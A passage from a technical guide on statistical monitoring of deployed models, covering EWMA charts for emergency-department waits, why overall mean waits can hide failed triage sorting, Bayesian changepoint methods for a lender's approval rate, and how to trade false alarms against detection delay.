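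Inertia also weakens the response to a single very bad day. With z at 46, a day must average about 85 minutes to raise an alarm immediately. With z at its lower limit, it must average almost two hours. The single-day chart raises an alarm at 64.5 minutes, regardless of earlier days. Ghasemian and Noorossana (2024), in a survey of inertia in EWMA charts, describe inertia as a major concern for engineers and statisticians.

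Lucas and Saccucci recommend adding single-day limits to the EWMA, so that the chart raises an alarm if either z or the day's own result is out of range. For an ARL near 500, they suggest setting these limits 4 to 4.5 standard deviations from the mean, because closer limits would add too many false alarms. In the department, the chart would then raise an alarm on any day when the average wait exceeds about 70 to 73 minutes. The extra limits make the chart more sensitive to isolated errors, such as a clock fault that adds an hour to every recorded wait on one day. Where such outliers are common, the team can leave a single extreme day out of the EWMA and raise an alarm only after two extreme days in a row.

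As with a CUSUM, a head start helps to detect a fault that is present at launch. The department can run two EWMAs, one starting halfway to the upper limit and the other halfway to the lower. This cuts the time to detect a six-minute rise from 10.3 days to 6.9, but it also reduces the ARL from 500 days to 468.

Statisticians have published many elaborate versions of the EWMA chart, such as an EWMA of an EWMA or an EWMA whose output is fed into a CUSUM. Knoth, Woodall and colleagues (2021) found in *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* that the added complexity brings no benefit. Many of the methods give older data more weight than new data. In a double EWMA with a = 0.1, today's wait has a weight of 1% and the wait from nine days ago has a weight of 3.9%. Such charts can look good in published comparisons because most comparisons assume that the change is present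 when monitoring starts, so no older normal data dilute it. The plain EWMA is better for a department that has been running its chart for a year, because it has plenty of older data.

### Skewed waits

Individual waits are skewed because most patients wait a fairly short time and a few wait for hours. Averaging over a day's patients reduces the skew but may not remove it. If the daily means are lognormal (their logarithms follow a normal distribution) with the same mean of 46 and standard deviation of 6, the single-day chart's ARL falls from 500 days to about 260. Nearly all of its false alarms are then for long waits.

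Skew affects the EWMA less, because z averages over many days and has less than a third of the skewness of a single day's mean. *A nonparametric control chart based on the Mann-Whitney statistic* (2008) found that an EWMA designed for small changes is quite robust to the shape of the distribution. For EWMA and CUSUM charts designed for large changes, the actual ARL could easily be double or half the intended value. Even the small-change EWMA was sensitive to errors in the variance. If the department's true standard deviation were 6.6 minutes instead of 6, its chart's ARL would fall to around 260 days.

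The usual remedy for skew is to chart logarithms, either of each day's mean or of each patient's wait before averaging. Taking the logarithm of the daily mean makes the chart more symmetrical and still gives long waits their full effect on the mean. Taking the logarithm of each wait first reduces the influence of the longest waits. Suppose nine patients wait 20 minutes and a tenth waits 280, which gives a mean of 46. If the tenth patient's wait doubles to 560 minutes, the ordinary mean rises by 61%, to 74, but the average of the individual logarithms, converted back to minutes, rises by only 7%. Averaging individual logarithms is therefore a poor choice if a failing model would leave a few patients waiting for many hours. It also needs a special rule for patients seen immediately, because zero has no logarithm.

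### Weekly and seasonal cycles

If waits are six minutes longer from December to February every year, a chart centred on 46 will raise an alarm around each 10 December. Widening the limits enough to prevent this would make the chart much less useful in the other nine months. It is better to chart differences from an expected value, as Feng and colleagues suggest, and to forecast that value from the season and the day of the week.

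Removing predictable variation can also speed up detection. Suppose that differences between weekdays alone have a standard deviation of 4 minutes, compared with 6 minutes overall. Variances add, so removing these differences leaves a standard deviation of √(36 − 16), or about 4.5 minutes. A six-minute rise is then 1.3 standard deviations instead of one, and the chart detects it in about seven days instead of ten.

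The main drawback is that the department needs at least a year of records to estimate a seasonal pattern, and one year contains only one winter, which may have been unusual. A forecast that updates itself also adjusts to a lasting change, as a moving baseline does. If the department forecasts each day's wait as the mean of the previous 28 days, the differences will again average zero four weeks after a six-minute rise.

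### Correlation between days

Even after the team has removed these cycles, one day's waits may resemble the next day's. Patients who are still waiting for a ward bed on Monday night occupy treatment rooms on Tuesday morning. If the correlation between one day and the next is φ, and correlations over longer gaps fall as φ², φ³ and so on, the final variance of z is

σ² × a/(2 − a) × [1 + φ(1 − a)]/[1 − φ(1 − a)].

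*Asymptotic behavior of the variance of the EWMA statistic for autoregressive processes* (Vermaat, van der Meulen and Does, 2008) gives this formula. The last factor is the effect of correlation. With φ = 0.4 and a = 0.1, it is 1.36/0.64, or 2.125, and its square root is 1.46. The true standard deviation of z is therefore 2.01 minutes, not 1.38, and the limits that the department thinks are 2.8 standard deviations from the mean are only 1.9 away. By a rough calculation, the ARL falls from 500 days to about 70, so the department would have about five false alarms a year.

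One remedy is to widen the limits by the factor of 1.46, to 40.4 and 51.6 minutes. Schmid and Schöne (1997) proved in *Some properties of the EWMA control chart in the presence of autocorrelation* that long runs without a false alarm are then more likely than with independent days, provided the data are normal and have no negative correlations. The ARL is therefore at least 500 days again, but the chart takes about 20 days to detect a six-minute rise.

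The department could instead forecast each day from the previous one and chart the forecast errors. With φ = 0.4, the forecast is 46 plus 0.4 times the previous day's distance from 46. When waits rise to 52 minutes, the first day is on average 6 minutes above its forecast. The forecasts then rise by 2.4 minutes, so later days average only 3.6 minutes above them. The forecast errors have a standard deviation of 5.5 minutes, so 3.6 minutes is 0.65 standard deviations, and detection again takes about 20 days. Neither remedy can avoid this delay, because ten correlated days contain less information than ten independent ones.

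Both remedies also require an estimate of the correlation. With 100 days of data, an estimate of 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.09, so the true value could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.6. Over that range, the factor for the limits goes from 1.2 to 1.8. Vermaat and colleagues compared ways of estimating the variance of z. If each day depends on the past only through the day before, estimating that one correlation and using the formula is usually more precise than estimating the correlations for 25 gaps separately. Adding an unnecessary second term to the model can reduce the efficiency of the estimate by up to 35%.

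### Why the overall mean can miss bad sorting

Even with well-chosen limits, an EWMA chart of the overall mean wait may not show that the department's model has failed. The model ranks patients by urgency, so it mainly affects who waits, and the mean may stay the same when the ranking fails. Suppose that 10 of every 100 patients are urgent and wait 10 minutes, while the other 90 wait 50. The mean is (10 × 10 + 90 × 50)/100 = 46 minutes. If the sorting becomes random, both groups wait 46 minutes on average, so the overall mean is unchanged although the wait for urgent patients has more than quadrupled.

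The mean stays the same because of a theorem about queues. Kleinrock (1965), in *A conservation law for a wide class of queueing disciplines*, proved that changing the order of service cannot change a certain weighted sum of the mean waits. For each group p of patients, let W_p be the mean wait and ρ_p the number of arrivals per minute multiplied by the mean treatment time in minutes. With a single clinician, ρ_p is the fraction of the clinician's time that the group takes up. In the form that Virtamo, in *Priority queues*, gives, the law is

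Σ ρ_p W_p = ρR/(1 − ρ),

where ρ is the total of the ρ_p, and R is the mean time left on the current treatment when a new patient arrives, counting zero if the clinician is free. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on the order in which patients are seen. If all groups have the same mean treatment time, the ρ_p are proportional to the numbers of patients, so the ordinary mean wait is also fixed.

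The department's numbers fit a queue with one clinician who is busy 80% of the time, with R = 9.2 minutes. Urgent patients take up 8% of the clinician's time. If they always go first, standard formulas give them a mean wait of 9.2/(1 − 0.08) = 10 minutes, and everyone else 9.2/[(1 − 0.08)(1 − 0.8)] = 50 minutes. If patients are seen in order of arrival, everyone waits 9.2/(1 − 0.8) = 46 minutes on average. According to *Some parametrized dynamic priority policies for 2-class M/G/1 queues* (2018), all the achievable pairs of mean waits for two groups lie on a straight line, with strict priority for one group at each end. If urgent patients always go last, which is the other end of the department's line, they wait 164 minutes on average and everyone else waits 33, so the overall mean is still 46.

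*On Kleinrock's Theorem* lists three conditions for the law: no server is idle while anyone is waiting, the order of service affects neither arrivals nor service times, and nobody interrupts a service once it has begun. Kleinrock also assumed that customers arrive at random, but *An Alternative Proof of a Conservation Law for the Queue G/G/1* extended the result to more general conditions. *Multi-Channel Cognitive Radio Networks* (2014) notes that an earlier version of the law for several servers holds only if service times have the same distribution in every group.

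A real emergency department does not meet most of these conditions. It has many clinicians, they leave one patient to save another, and a patient whose condition worsens in the queue may need longer treatment. The law is therefore only approximate there, and the overall mean may change when sorting fails, but the change may be small, and the mean can even fall. Suppose urgent patients take twice as long to treat as others. The law then keeps constant a mean in which each urgent patient counts twice, (20 × 10 + 90 × 50)/110 = 42.7 minutes. If sorting becomes random, everyone waits 42.7 minutes on average, so the overall mean falls from 46 to 42.7 minutes and the failure looks like an improvement. *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023) describes the reverse case, in which prioritizing people who need less service time reduces the overall mean.

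The overall mean is still useful for detecting lost capacity. *Joint Service Depth and Priority Design in Queueing Systems* (2026) explains that leaving servers idle or deliberately holding customers back can only lengthen the time people spend in the system. A lasting rise in the overall mean may therefore point to closed rooms, missing staff or more arrivals. The department should keep that chart alongside one that can detect bad sorting.

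The second chart must group patients by their true urgency, not the urgency the model assigned. In the following table, the model always flags 10 of every 100 patients, and the flagged patients go to the front of the queue. All entries are mean waits in minutes.

| Sorting | Flagged patients | Unflagged patients | Truly urgent patients | Other patients | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10 | 50 | 10 | 50 | 46 |
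| Half of urgent patients missed | 10 | 50 | 30 | 48 | 46 |
| Random | 10 | 50 | 46 | 46 | 46 |

The waits of flagged and unflagged patients stay the same however bad the model becomes, because flagged patients still go first. Only the columns for true urgency change.

Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) grouped patients by their true condition for this kind of comparison in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*. The researchers, from the US Food and Drug Administration, simulated a radiologist's queue of brain scans. In one scenario, a model flagged suspected blockages of a large artery, but no model flagged subdural bleeding, which is also urgent. Patients with a blockage waited less, and those with bleeding waited longer. In a moderately busy clinic, the model saved patients with a blockage the most time when it wrongly flagged about 20%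 of the scans without one, and patients with bleeding then waited up to about 15 minutes longer. With more false flags, the time saved shrank and the extra wait for patients with bleeding grew to about 50 minutes. These results come from simulations, but they show that even a model that works as intended can lengthen the wait for urgent patients whose condition it was not built to find.

In the invented department, a chart of only the truly urgent patients would detect a failing model quickly. Suppose 10 such patients arrive each day and their waits have a standard deviation of 10 minutes. If the waits are independent, the daily mean has a standard deviation of 3.2 minutes, and an EWMA with the same a and L has an upper limit of 12.0 minutes. If the model starts to miss half of these patients, their mean wait rises to 30 minutes and z typically crosses the limit on the second day. However,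 the department can plot each day's mean only once it knows who was truly urgent, which may require a final diagnosis or a clinician's later review. Nurses who notice bad scores and reorder the queue themselves can also keep urgent waits short while the model is failing.

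## Bayesian changepoint methods

A *Bayesian changepoint method* uses the data so far to compute the probability that something has changed. Staff cannot read this probability from a CUSUM total, such as 6. The method requires the team to supply a *prior*, the probability of a change before any data arrived.

### Shiryaev's rule

The mathematician Albert Shiryaev developed the basic rule in the early 1960s. As with a CUSUM, the team specifies how the stream behaves before and after the change. It also specifies ρ, the chance that a change arrives in any one period if none has arrived yet. Let p_t be the probability, after t periods of data, that the change has happened. Each period, the team first allows for a new change:

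q_t = p_(t−1) + (1 − p_(t−1))ρ,

and then takes in the new data:

p_t = q_t L_t/(q_t L_t + 1 − q_t).

Here L_t is the *likelihood ratio* of the period's data, and log L_t is the score that a CUSUM adds up. The method raises an alarm when p_t reaches a chosen level A.

Suppose the lender expects one change a year on average, so ρ is 1/365 per day, and about 565 applicants are approved on each of four days. Each day's count is 7.39 times as likely under an approval rate of 55% as under 60%.

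| Day | Probability of a change before the day's data | Probability after the day's data | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 2% | 2 |
| 2 | 2% | 15% | 4 |
| 3 | 15% | 56% | 6 |
| 4 | 56% | 91% | 8 |

With A = 0.9, the alarm comes on the fourth day, the same day as with the lender's CUSUM and its threshold of 8.

Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, give a short proof that the false alarm probability is at most 1 − A. The alarm comes when p_t reaches A, so the probability that nothing has changed yet, 1 − p_t, is then at most 1 − A. This bound holds for every possible stream, so it also holds on average. With A = 0.9, the chance of an alarm before the change is at most 10%. That chance covers the whole period from the start of monitoring to the change, and the prior describes how long that period is likely to be. Shiryaev also proved that, if ρ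 is constant, no rule that meets the same limit on false alarms has a shorter mean delay.

The bound can be loose, because the probability of a change often jumps well past A. In the example, a rule with A = 0.6 also raises the alarm on the fourth day, when the probability that nothing has changed is 9%, well below the bound of 40%.

A wrong prior causes more trouble. Suppose the lender updates p after every decision, so that it barely overshoots A, and keeps A at 0.9 and the assumed rate at one change a year. By a rough calculation, the ARL is then a little over nine years. If changes really come once a year, about one alarm in ten arrives before the change. If they come once a decade, about half of the alarms arrive before the change, although p is still about 0.9 at each alarm. By the same reasoning, the CUSUM, with an ARL of 21 months, has a 36% chance of raising a false alarm before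 the change if there is one real change a year.

### The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic

A team that cannot justify any value of ρ can use the *Shiryaev–Roberts statistic*:

R_t = (1 + R_(t−1))L_t, starting from R_0 = 0.

When ρ is small, the odds of a change, p/(1 − p), are close to ρR. Dividing the odds by ρ and letting ρ shrink to zero therefore leaves R, which does not depend on the prior chance of a change. In the lender's example, R is 7, 62, 466 and 3,448 on the four days. Dividing the last figure by 365 gives odds of 9.4 to 1, almost the same as in Shiryaev's rule.

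R adds up the likelihood ratios for every possible changepoint, whereas a CUSUM keeps only the largest. On the fourth day, the likelihood ratio is 2,982 for a change before day 1, 404 for one before day 2, 55 for day 3 and 7 for day 4. R is their sum, 3,448, and the CUSUM total of 8 is the logarithm of 2,982.

The threshold B is easy to set. While nothing has changed, L averages 1, so R rises by an average of one per period, and the mean of R at the time of an alarm equals the mean time elapsed. An alarm requires R to reach B, so the ARL is at least B. If the lender has the baseline right, a threshold of 3,650 guarantees an ARL of at least 3,650 daily updates, or about ten years.

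The lender still needs a prior to know the chance that an alarm is false. If the chance of a change is a constant ρ each day, *Asymptotic Bayesian Theory of Quickest Change Detection for Hidden Markov Models* (2016) gives an upper bound of (1 − ρ)/(ρB) on the probability of a false alarm. With B = 3,650 and one change a year, the bound is just under 10%. With one change a decade, it is almost 100%, which is too high to be useful.

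CUSUM minimises the worst-case mean delay. *On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2007) proves that the Shiryaev–Roberts rule minimises the sum of the mean delays over all possible changepoints, among rules with at least the same ARL. Halme and Koivunen simulated CUSUM, Shiryaev–Roberts and two versions of Shiryaev's rule, each set to an ARL of 1,000, with a mean shift of half a standard deviation. Every method was slowest when the change came at the first observation, and CUSUM had the shortest delay in that case. The other methods were faster than CUSUM for later changes. These results slightly favour the other methods for a model that has been running normally for months, and CUSUM for a fault present at launch.

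### Bayesian online changepoint detection

Shiryaev's rule and the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic both require the lender to specify the new approval rate in advance, and they consider only one change. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) removed both restrictions. Fearnhead and Liu independently published a similar method the same year, as *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) notes.

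After every decision, the method computes a probability for each possible *run length*, the number of observations since the last change. It requires a *hazard rate* H, the chance that the current run ends at any given step. With a constant H of 1/365,000 per decision, the lender's runs last 365,000 decisions, or one year, on average.

The method also needs a way to predict the next outcome within a run. For approvals, the usual choice is the *Beta–Bernoulli model*. Each run has an unknown approval rate, and a Beta(a, b) distribution represents the uncertainty about that rate. The numbers a and b behave like counts of approvals and declines, so the predicted chance of an approval is a/(a + b). Each approval adds 1 to a, and each decline adds 1 to b. If a new run starts from Beta(6, 4), the lender begins as though it had already seen six approvals and four declines in that run.

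When a decision arrives, the method goes through these steps:

1. For each run length, it computes the probability that the run's counts gave to this decision.
2. *Growth:* it multiplies each run length's old probability by that prediction and by 1 − H. The result belongs to a run that is one decision longer.
3. *Reset:* it multiplies the same old probabilities and predictions by H instead, and adds them all up. The result belongs to a run length of zero.
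4. It divides everything by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1.
5. It updates the counts and gives the new run its starting counts.

The next table shows the arithmetic for a high hazard rate of 1/1,000 and only two candidate runs. One run covers the last 1,000 decisions, including 600 approvals. The other covers the last 20, including six approvals. The next decision is a decline.

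| Start of the run | Counts | Old probability | Predicted chance of a decline | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 decisions ago | Beta(606, 404) | 99% | 40% | 98.4% |
| 20 decisions ago | Beta(12, 18) | 1% | 60% | 1.5% |
| With the next decision | Beta(6, 4) | – | – | 0.1% |

The shorter run predicted the decline better, so it gains probability. If declines keep coming at that rate, it will overtake the longer run.

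### From run lengths to an alarm

In Adams and MacKay's version with a constant hazard rate H, an alarm cannot be based on the probability of a run length of zero, because that probability is always exactly H. The reset step multiplies the sum of all the old terms by H, and the growth step multiplies the same sum by 1 − H, so the division in step 4 leaves a probability of H for zero, as in the table's last row. A run length of zero means that a new run starts with the next decision, so no data about that run exist yet.

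Adams and MacKay wanted good predictions of the next observation and gave no rule for raising an alarm. They demonstrated the method on borehole measurements, share prices and the dates of mining disasters, but did not measure false alarms or delay. According to *Distributed Consensus Algorithm for Decision-Making in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit* (2023), later users of the method seldom analysed these either. Several alarm rules are possible, and they behave differently.

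The method in *Bayesian Autoregressive Online Change-Point Detection with Time-Varying Parameters* (2024) starts a new regime when the most probable run length is zero. This rule can work only if the newest observation already counts towards the new run and a single observation can be very surprising. A single approval or decline is never very surprising, so the rule would not suit the lender's individual decisions.

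The lender could instead add up the probabilities of all runs that began within the last 30 days. If the model assumes one change a year on average, this sum is about 8% before any data arrive, and a real fall in approvals pushes it towards 100%. The sum drops again once the change is more than 30 days old, so the lender has to record the alarm when it happens.

Ross (2013), in *Sequential Change Detection in the Presence of Unknown Parameters*, raises an alarm when the probability of no change since monitoring began falls below a limit, which is close to Shiryaev's rule. This works less well on a long stream because the prior alone lowers that probability. If one change a year is expected, the prior probability of no change is only 14% after two years. Yang, Fearnhead and Grose (2026), in *Bagel*, argue that such a prior ignores the fact that if a large change had happened long ago, the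 team would probably have noticed and stepped in. They keep the prior probability that a change has happened constant over time and spread it evenly over the possible dates. The resulting statistic resembles Shiryaev–Roberts.

Yang and colleagues then set the threshold on simulated streams without a change. Martin, Satterthwaite and Barnett (2026), in *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection*, also use simulation, choosing the threshold that gives a desired probability of a false alarm within a moving window. After calibration, the prior probability of a change no longer matters, because a different prior would give a different threshold but exactly the same alarms. But an alarm at a threshold of 0.9 no longer means that the lender is 90% sure of a change.

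A fourth approach restarts the calculation at each alarm. While nothing has changed, most of the probability stays with the run that began at the last restart. The method raises an alarm when a run that began later becomes more probable than that one. *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves limits on false alarms and delay for a rule of this kind. The limits depend on a tuning parameter, which has to be large enough for prompt detection but not so large that the limit on false alarms no longer holds.

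*A Bayesian framework for change-point detection with uncertainty quantification* (2025) points out that even a stream without a change has a most probable change date. Whichever rule the lender picks, it should therefore not treat that date as evidence of a change. An earlier rule for finished records declared a change if the set of dates holding most of the probability covered no more than half the record. The 2025 paper warns that this can produce too many false positives, and replaces the limit of T/2, where T is the record length, with (log T)^(1+δ), where δ is small. For a year of daily figures and δ = 0.1, the limit falls from 182 days to seven.

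### How much the priors matter

*Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) notes that a higher hazard rate makes the method more sensitive. If the lender assumes one change a decade instead of one a year, the four days in the first example bring the probability to 49% rather than 91%, and a fifth such day brings it to 87%. A tenfold error in the hazard rate therefore changes the delay by little more than a day in this example, but it has a much larger effect on the share of false alarms, as the calculation for Shiryaev's rule showed.

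The prior for the new approval rate can do more damage. Suppose the lender knows that its baseline is 60% and then approves 550 of 1,000 applicants in a day. The strength of the evidence depends on what it expected a fault to look like:

| Prior for the approval rate after a change | Factor by which the day favours a change |
|---|---|
| Exactly 55% | 172 |
| Centred on 60%, standard deviation 5 points: Beta(57, 38) | 33 |
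| Any rate from 0% to 100% equally likely: Beta(1, 1) | 7 |
| Nearly all weight close to 0% or 100%: Beta(0.01, 0.01) | 0.13 |

Statisticians sometimes choose a prior like the last one because its small counts seem to add almost no information. Here it makes the same day's data evidence against a change, an instance of *Lindley's paradox*. A prior that spreads its weight over many implausible rates leaves little for the plausible ones, so the actual data have low probability under the hypothesis of a change.

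Ross showed the same problem in simulations comparing the Bayesian method with a likelihood-ratio test set to an ARL of 200. Each stream contained 50 exponentially distributed observations followed by a change. With one standard uninformative prior, the Bayesian method never detected a change. When the rate of the distribution went from 5 to 10, the method with a vague prior centred on 1 raised the alarm at least 57 observations later than the test. A prior centred on 7.5, halfway between the true rates, gave the best results. With a suitable threshold, it detected the change about eight observations sooner than the test, and false alarms fell from 14% of streams to 2%.

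The best-performing prior used knowledge of the coming change. A lender that has recorded the size of past faults could build such a prior from its own history. A lender without such records could use a prior centred on its baseline, as in the table's second row, and check by simulation how quickly the method detects the falls that matter.

### Outliers

The method tends to wrongly flag a single extreme result as a change. *Bernstein Polynomial Processes for Continuous Time Change Detection* (2025) explains that an outlier can look like two changes, one just before it and one just after.

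Suppose a clock fault in the emergency department causes one day's mean wait to be recorded as 85 minutes. Under a normal distribution with the baseline standard deviation of 6 minutes, such a day is almost impossible. If the department assumes one change a year, and expects the mean wait on the first day after a change to be distributed around 46 minutes with a standard deviation of 20, that one day raises the probability of a change to more than 99.99%.

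One remedy, used in that paper, is to replace the normal distribution with Student's t, whose heavier tails allow for occasional extremes. With four degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, the 85-minute day raises the probability of a change to only about 18%. If the next day is ordinary, the probability falls back, but if it also averages 85 minutes, the probability rises above 99%. The drawback is that the method takes a day longer to detect a real overnight collapse in the department.

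Another approach, derived in *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025), changes the update itself to a formula that limits the influence of outliers and needs no repeated approximation at each step. In the paper's tests on data with outliers, the method predicted at least as well as existing robust methods, with much less computation. These were mainly tests of prediction, so they do not show how quickly an alarm built on the method would go off.

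Outliers are not a reason to choose CUSUM over a Bayesian method, because CUSUM methods that assume normal or similarly light-tailed data often fail on streams with outliers too. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) notes this problem and develops robust alternatives.

Neither remedy helps when the baseline lacks some of the ordinary variation. Yang and colleagues applied their method to a week of requests to a large language model on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. They used Friday as the baseline, modelled the daily cycle and monitored the average length of the model's answers to coding requests. The method dated changes to Saturday, Sunday and Monday mornings. The first alarm came 35 minutes after the estimated change, and the second, for a change in the daily pattern, took 23 hours. No independent record shows what happened, but the dates suggest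 that the method detected differences between weekday and weekend use, which a baseline of one Friday could not include.

### Computing cost

Shiryaev's rule needs one short calculation per observation. Adams and MacKay's method adds another possible run length with every decision, so after a year the lender would be updating 365,000 of them each time. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the longest runs once their combined probability is below a limit such as 1 in 10,000.

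Discarding improbable runs, or *pruning*, can slow detection, because a run that looks improbable now may turn out to fit best once more data arrive. Yang and colleagues tested this for a method that allows one change, using simulated streams whose mean changed after 1,000 observations. The exact calculation took 282 observations on average to detect the change. Keeping only the 50 most probable change dates raised the delay to 306, and the share of streams with a false alarm or a missed change rose from 4% to 8%. Their alternative merges neighbouring dates that imply similar behaviour after the change. With the same limit of 50 dates, its average delay was 282, equal to that of the exact calculation. For an abrupt change in a trend, the delays were 346 observations for the exact calculation, 348 with merging and 409 with pruning. The method handles measurements with normally distributed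 noise, so the lender could apply it to daily totals but not directly to single decisions.

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) compared Bayesian monitoring with a form of CUSUM on simulated clinical models. The two often raised alarms at similar times when the priors were well chosen, but the Bayesian method took hours to run, compared with seconds for the CUSUM. On hospital records, both methods' charts began to rise in May 2020, and both raised alarms late that year.

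Most of that gap comes from the software. Feng and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a general-purpose *sampler* that approximates a probability distribution by drawing many values from it. The sampler cannot continue from its previous answer, so it started again on the full record after every new observation. A stream of 1,000 observations therefore takes 1,000 runs, which read about 500,000 observations in total even if each run reads its data only once. A recursive method reads each observation only once. Recursive Bayesian methods can be fast even on large data. For example, *BLAST* (2025) updates the run-length probabilities for images of 50 by 40 pixels in seconds.

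Other software would remove only part of the difficulty. The monitoring model was a logistic regression with unknown coefficients. Unlike the Beta–Bernoulli model, it has no simple counts to update, so any Bayesian method for it must use an approximation. Feng and colleagues suggest one that could be updated step by step, but existing versions did not cover a single changepoint. *Quickest Change-point Detection in Generalized Linear Models with Variational Estimation* (2026) covers the family of models that includes logistic regression. It uses a fast approximation from Bayesian statistics to estimate the coefficients after the change, and feeds the estimates into a CUSUM. The false alarm guarantee does not depend on how accurate the estimates are. As the required ARL grows, the ratio of the method's worst-case delay to that of a CUSUM with the true coefficients tends to 1. Because the method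 is a CUSUM, it does not give a probability that a change has happened.

The similarity in alarm times also deserves some caution. In the simulations, Feng and colleagues matched the prior for the size of the change to its true size, which a hospital would not know. In one set of simulations, the Bayesian method detected far fewer changes than the CUSUM. The researchers attribute this partly to the method's assumption of a single change, when the simulated data shifted twice. A faster sampler would not correct that assumption. The method also did worse when there was only one shift, possibly because the sampler requires smooth formulas and the model in that simulation was not smooth everywhere.

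## Trading false alarms against detection delay

Whichever method a team picks, it has to decide how much evidence justifies an alarm. For a CUSUM that adds up log-likelihood ratios, simple formulas link the threshold h to the ARL and the detection delay, so the lender can work out both for each threshold before it starts monitoring.

### From a threshold to a delay

Halme and Koivunen give a lower bound of e^h on the ARL of such a chart. The bound follows from the guarantee for the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic R, because R is at least e^h whenever the CUSUM total reaches h. A team that wants an ARL of at least A can therefore set h to ln A.

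After a change, each observation adds I units of evidence to the total on average, where I is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the delay is roughly h/I. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains that no method can do much better, because an ARL of A requires about ln A units of evidence before an alarm and each observation supplies only I on average.

For the lender's fall from 60% to 55%, I is 0.00515. The lender makes 365,000 decisions a year, so guaranteeing at most one false alarm a year on average requires h = ln 365,000 = 12.8. The delay is then about 2,490 decisions, or 2.5 days. If the lender accepts one false alarm a month, h falls to 10.3 and the delay to 2.0 days. Allowing twelve times as many false alarms shortens the delay by only half a day, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the ARL.

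The volume of decisions matters far more. A small lender with 50 decisions a day would need about 38 days to detect the change if it allowed one false alarm a year, and 28 days if it allowed one a month. The size of the change also matters, because the evidence per decision is roughly proportional to its square. A fall to 58% supplies evidence of only 0.00083 per decision, so a chart built for that fall takes about 15 days even at 1,000 decisions a day. Some other data streams supply much more evidence per observation. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* monitors a language model's text for the point where it starts to make things up, and estimates the evidence at about 3.5 per token (a word or part of a word), almost 700 times as much as each loan decision supplies in the small lender's case.

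### How cautious the guarantee is

The lender's earlier threshold of 8 gave an ARL of about 640,000 decisions, although e⁸ is only 2,981. Both figures are correct, because e^h is a lower bound and here a very loose one. *Online change-point detection for a transient change* (2021) gives a more accurate formula:

ARL ≈ e^h/(Iζ²) − h/I₀ − 1/(Iζ).

Here I₀ is the average amount by which the scores fall per observation before the change, and ζ corrects for the total overshooting the threshold. For the lender, ζ is slightly below 1 and the first term is about 215 × e^h, so with h = 12.8, false alarms would come about once every 200 years rather than once a year.

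The gap is widest for faint changes. The bound in effect counts every decision as a separate chance of a false alarm. But when a change is faint, each decision carries little evidence, so sums that start at neighbouring decisions are almost identical and cross the threshold together. This leaves far fewer separate chances than the bound counts.

The next table compares the two ways of setting the threshold for a fall to 55%. The last two columns use the same random-walk approximation as the CUSUM section.

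| Decisions a day | False alarms | Threshold from ln A | Delay | Threshold from the accurate formula | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | One a year | 12.8 | 2.5 days | 7.4 | 1.3 days |
| 1,000 | One a month | 10.3 | 2.0 days | 5.0 | 0.8 days |
| 50 | One a year | 9.8 | 38 days | 4.5 | 14 days |
| 50 | One a month | 7.3 | 28 days | 2.3 | 6 days |

For a fall to 58% at full volume, the accurate threshold for one false alarm a year is 5.7, and the delay drops from 15 days to about six.

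The large lender may still prefer the cautious threshold, since it adds only about a day to the detection delay and leaves room for error. If the true baseline is 59.4% rather than 60%, a chart with h = 12.8 still has an ARL of about 16 years. The same margin would add more than three weeks to the small lender's delay, so the small lender has good reason to calculate or simulate the threshold properly.

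### What an average run length promises

An ARL of 500 days does not mean 500 quiet days. For CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts charts with high thresholds, the time to a false alarm is approximately exponential, as *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* proves. The chance of a false alarm within m days is therefore about

1 − e^(−m/ARL).

Xie and colleagues note that statisticians also use this approximation for other charts and find it highly accurate in practice. For the emergency department's EWMA chart, which has an ARL of 500 days, the approximation gives a 52% chance of a false alarm within a year and a 10% chance of one within the first 53 days.

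*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) gives a bound that doesn't rely on the exponential approximation. For statistics such as Shiryaev–Roberts, with a threshold of A, the chance of a false alarm within m observations is at most m/A. With daily updates, a threshold of 500 limits the chance of a false alarm within a year to 73%. This is looser than the approximation's 52%, but it is guaranteed to hold if the baseline is right.

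A manager who asks for "a 5% chance of a false alarm this year" needs a much longer ARL, about 7,100 days, or 19 and a half years. With a CUSUM, the lender's threshold for the 55% fall rises from 7.4 to 10.4, but the delay rises only from 1.3 days to about 1.9. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) proves a lower limit on delay for this kind of requirement. As the period T gets longer, the limit grows with log T + log(1/δ), where δ is the permitted false alarm probability, so a longer period or a stricter probability adds to the delay only logarithmically.

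### Setting the threshold from costs

The lender can also derive the ARL from what false alarms and delays cost. Let C be the cost of a false alarm, D the cost of each decision of delay, and λ the chance of a real change at any one decision. With an ARL of A, the average cost per decision is approximately

C/A + λD(ln A + constant)/I.

The first term is the cost of false alarms and the second is the cost of delay. The constant allows for the gap between e^h and the true ARL. Setting the derivative with respect to A to zero removes the constant and gives

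A = CI/(λD).

The best average run length (ARL) is the cost of a false alarm times the evidence per decision, divided by the product of the rate of real changes and the cost of delay per decision.

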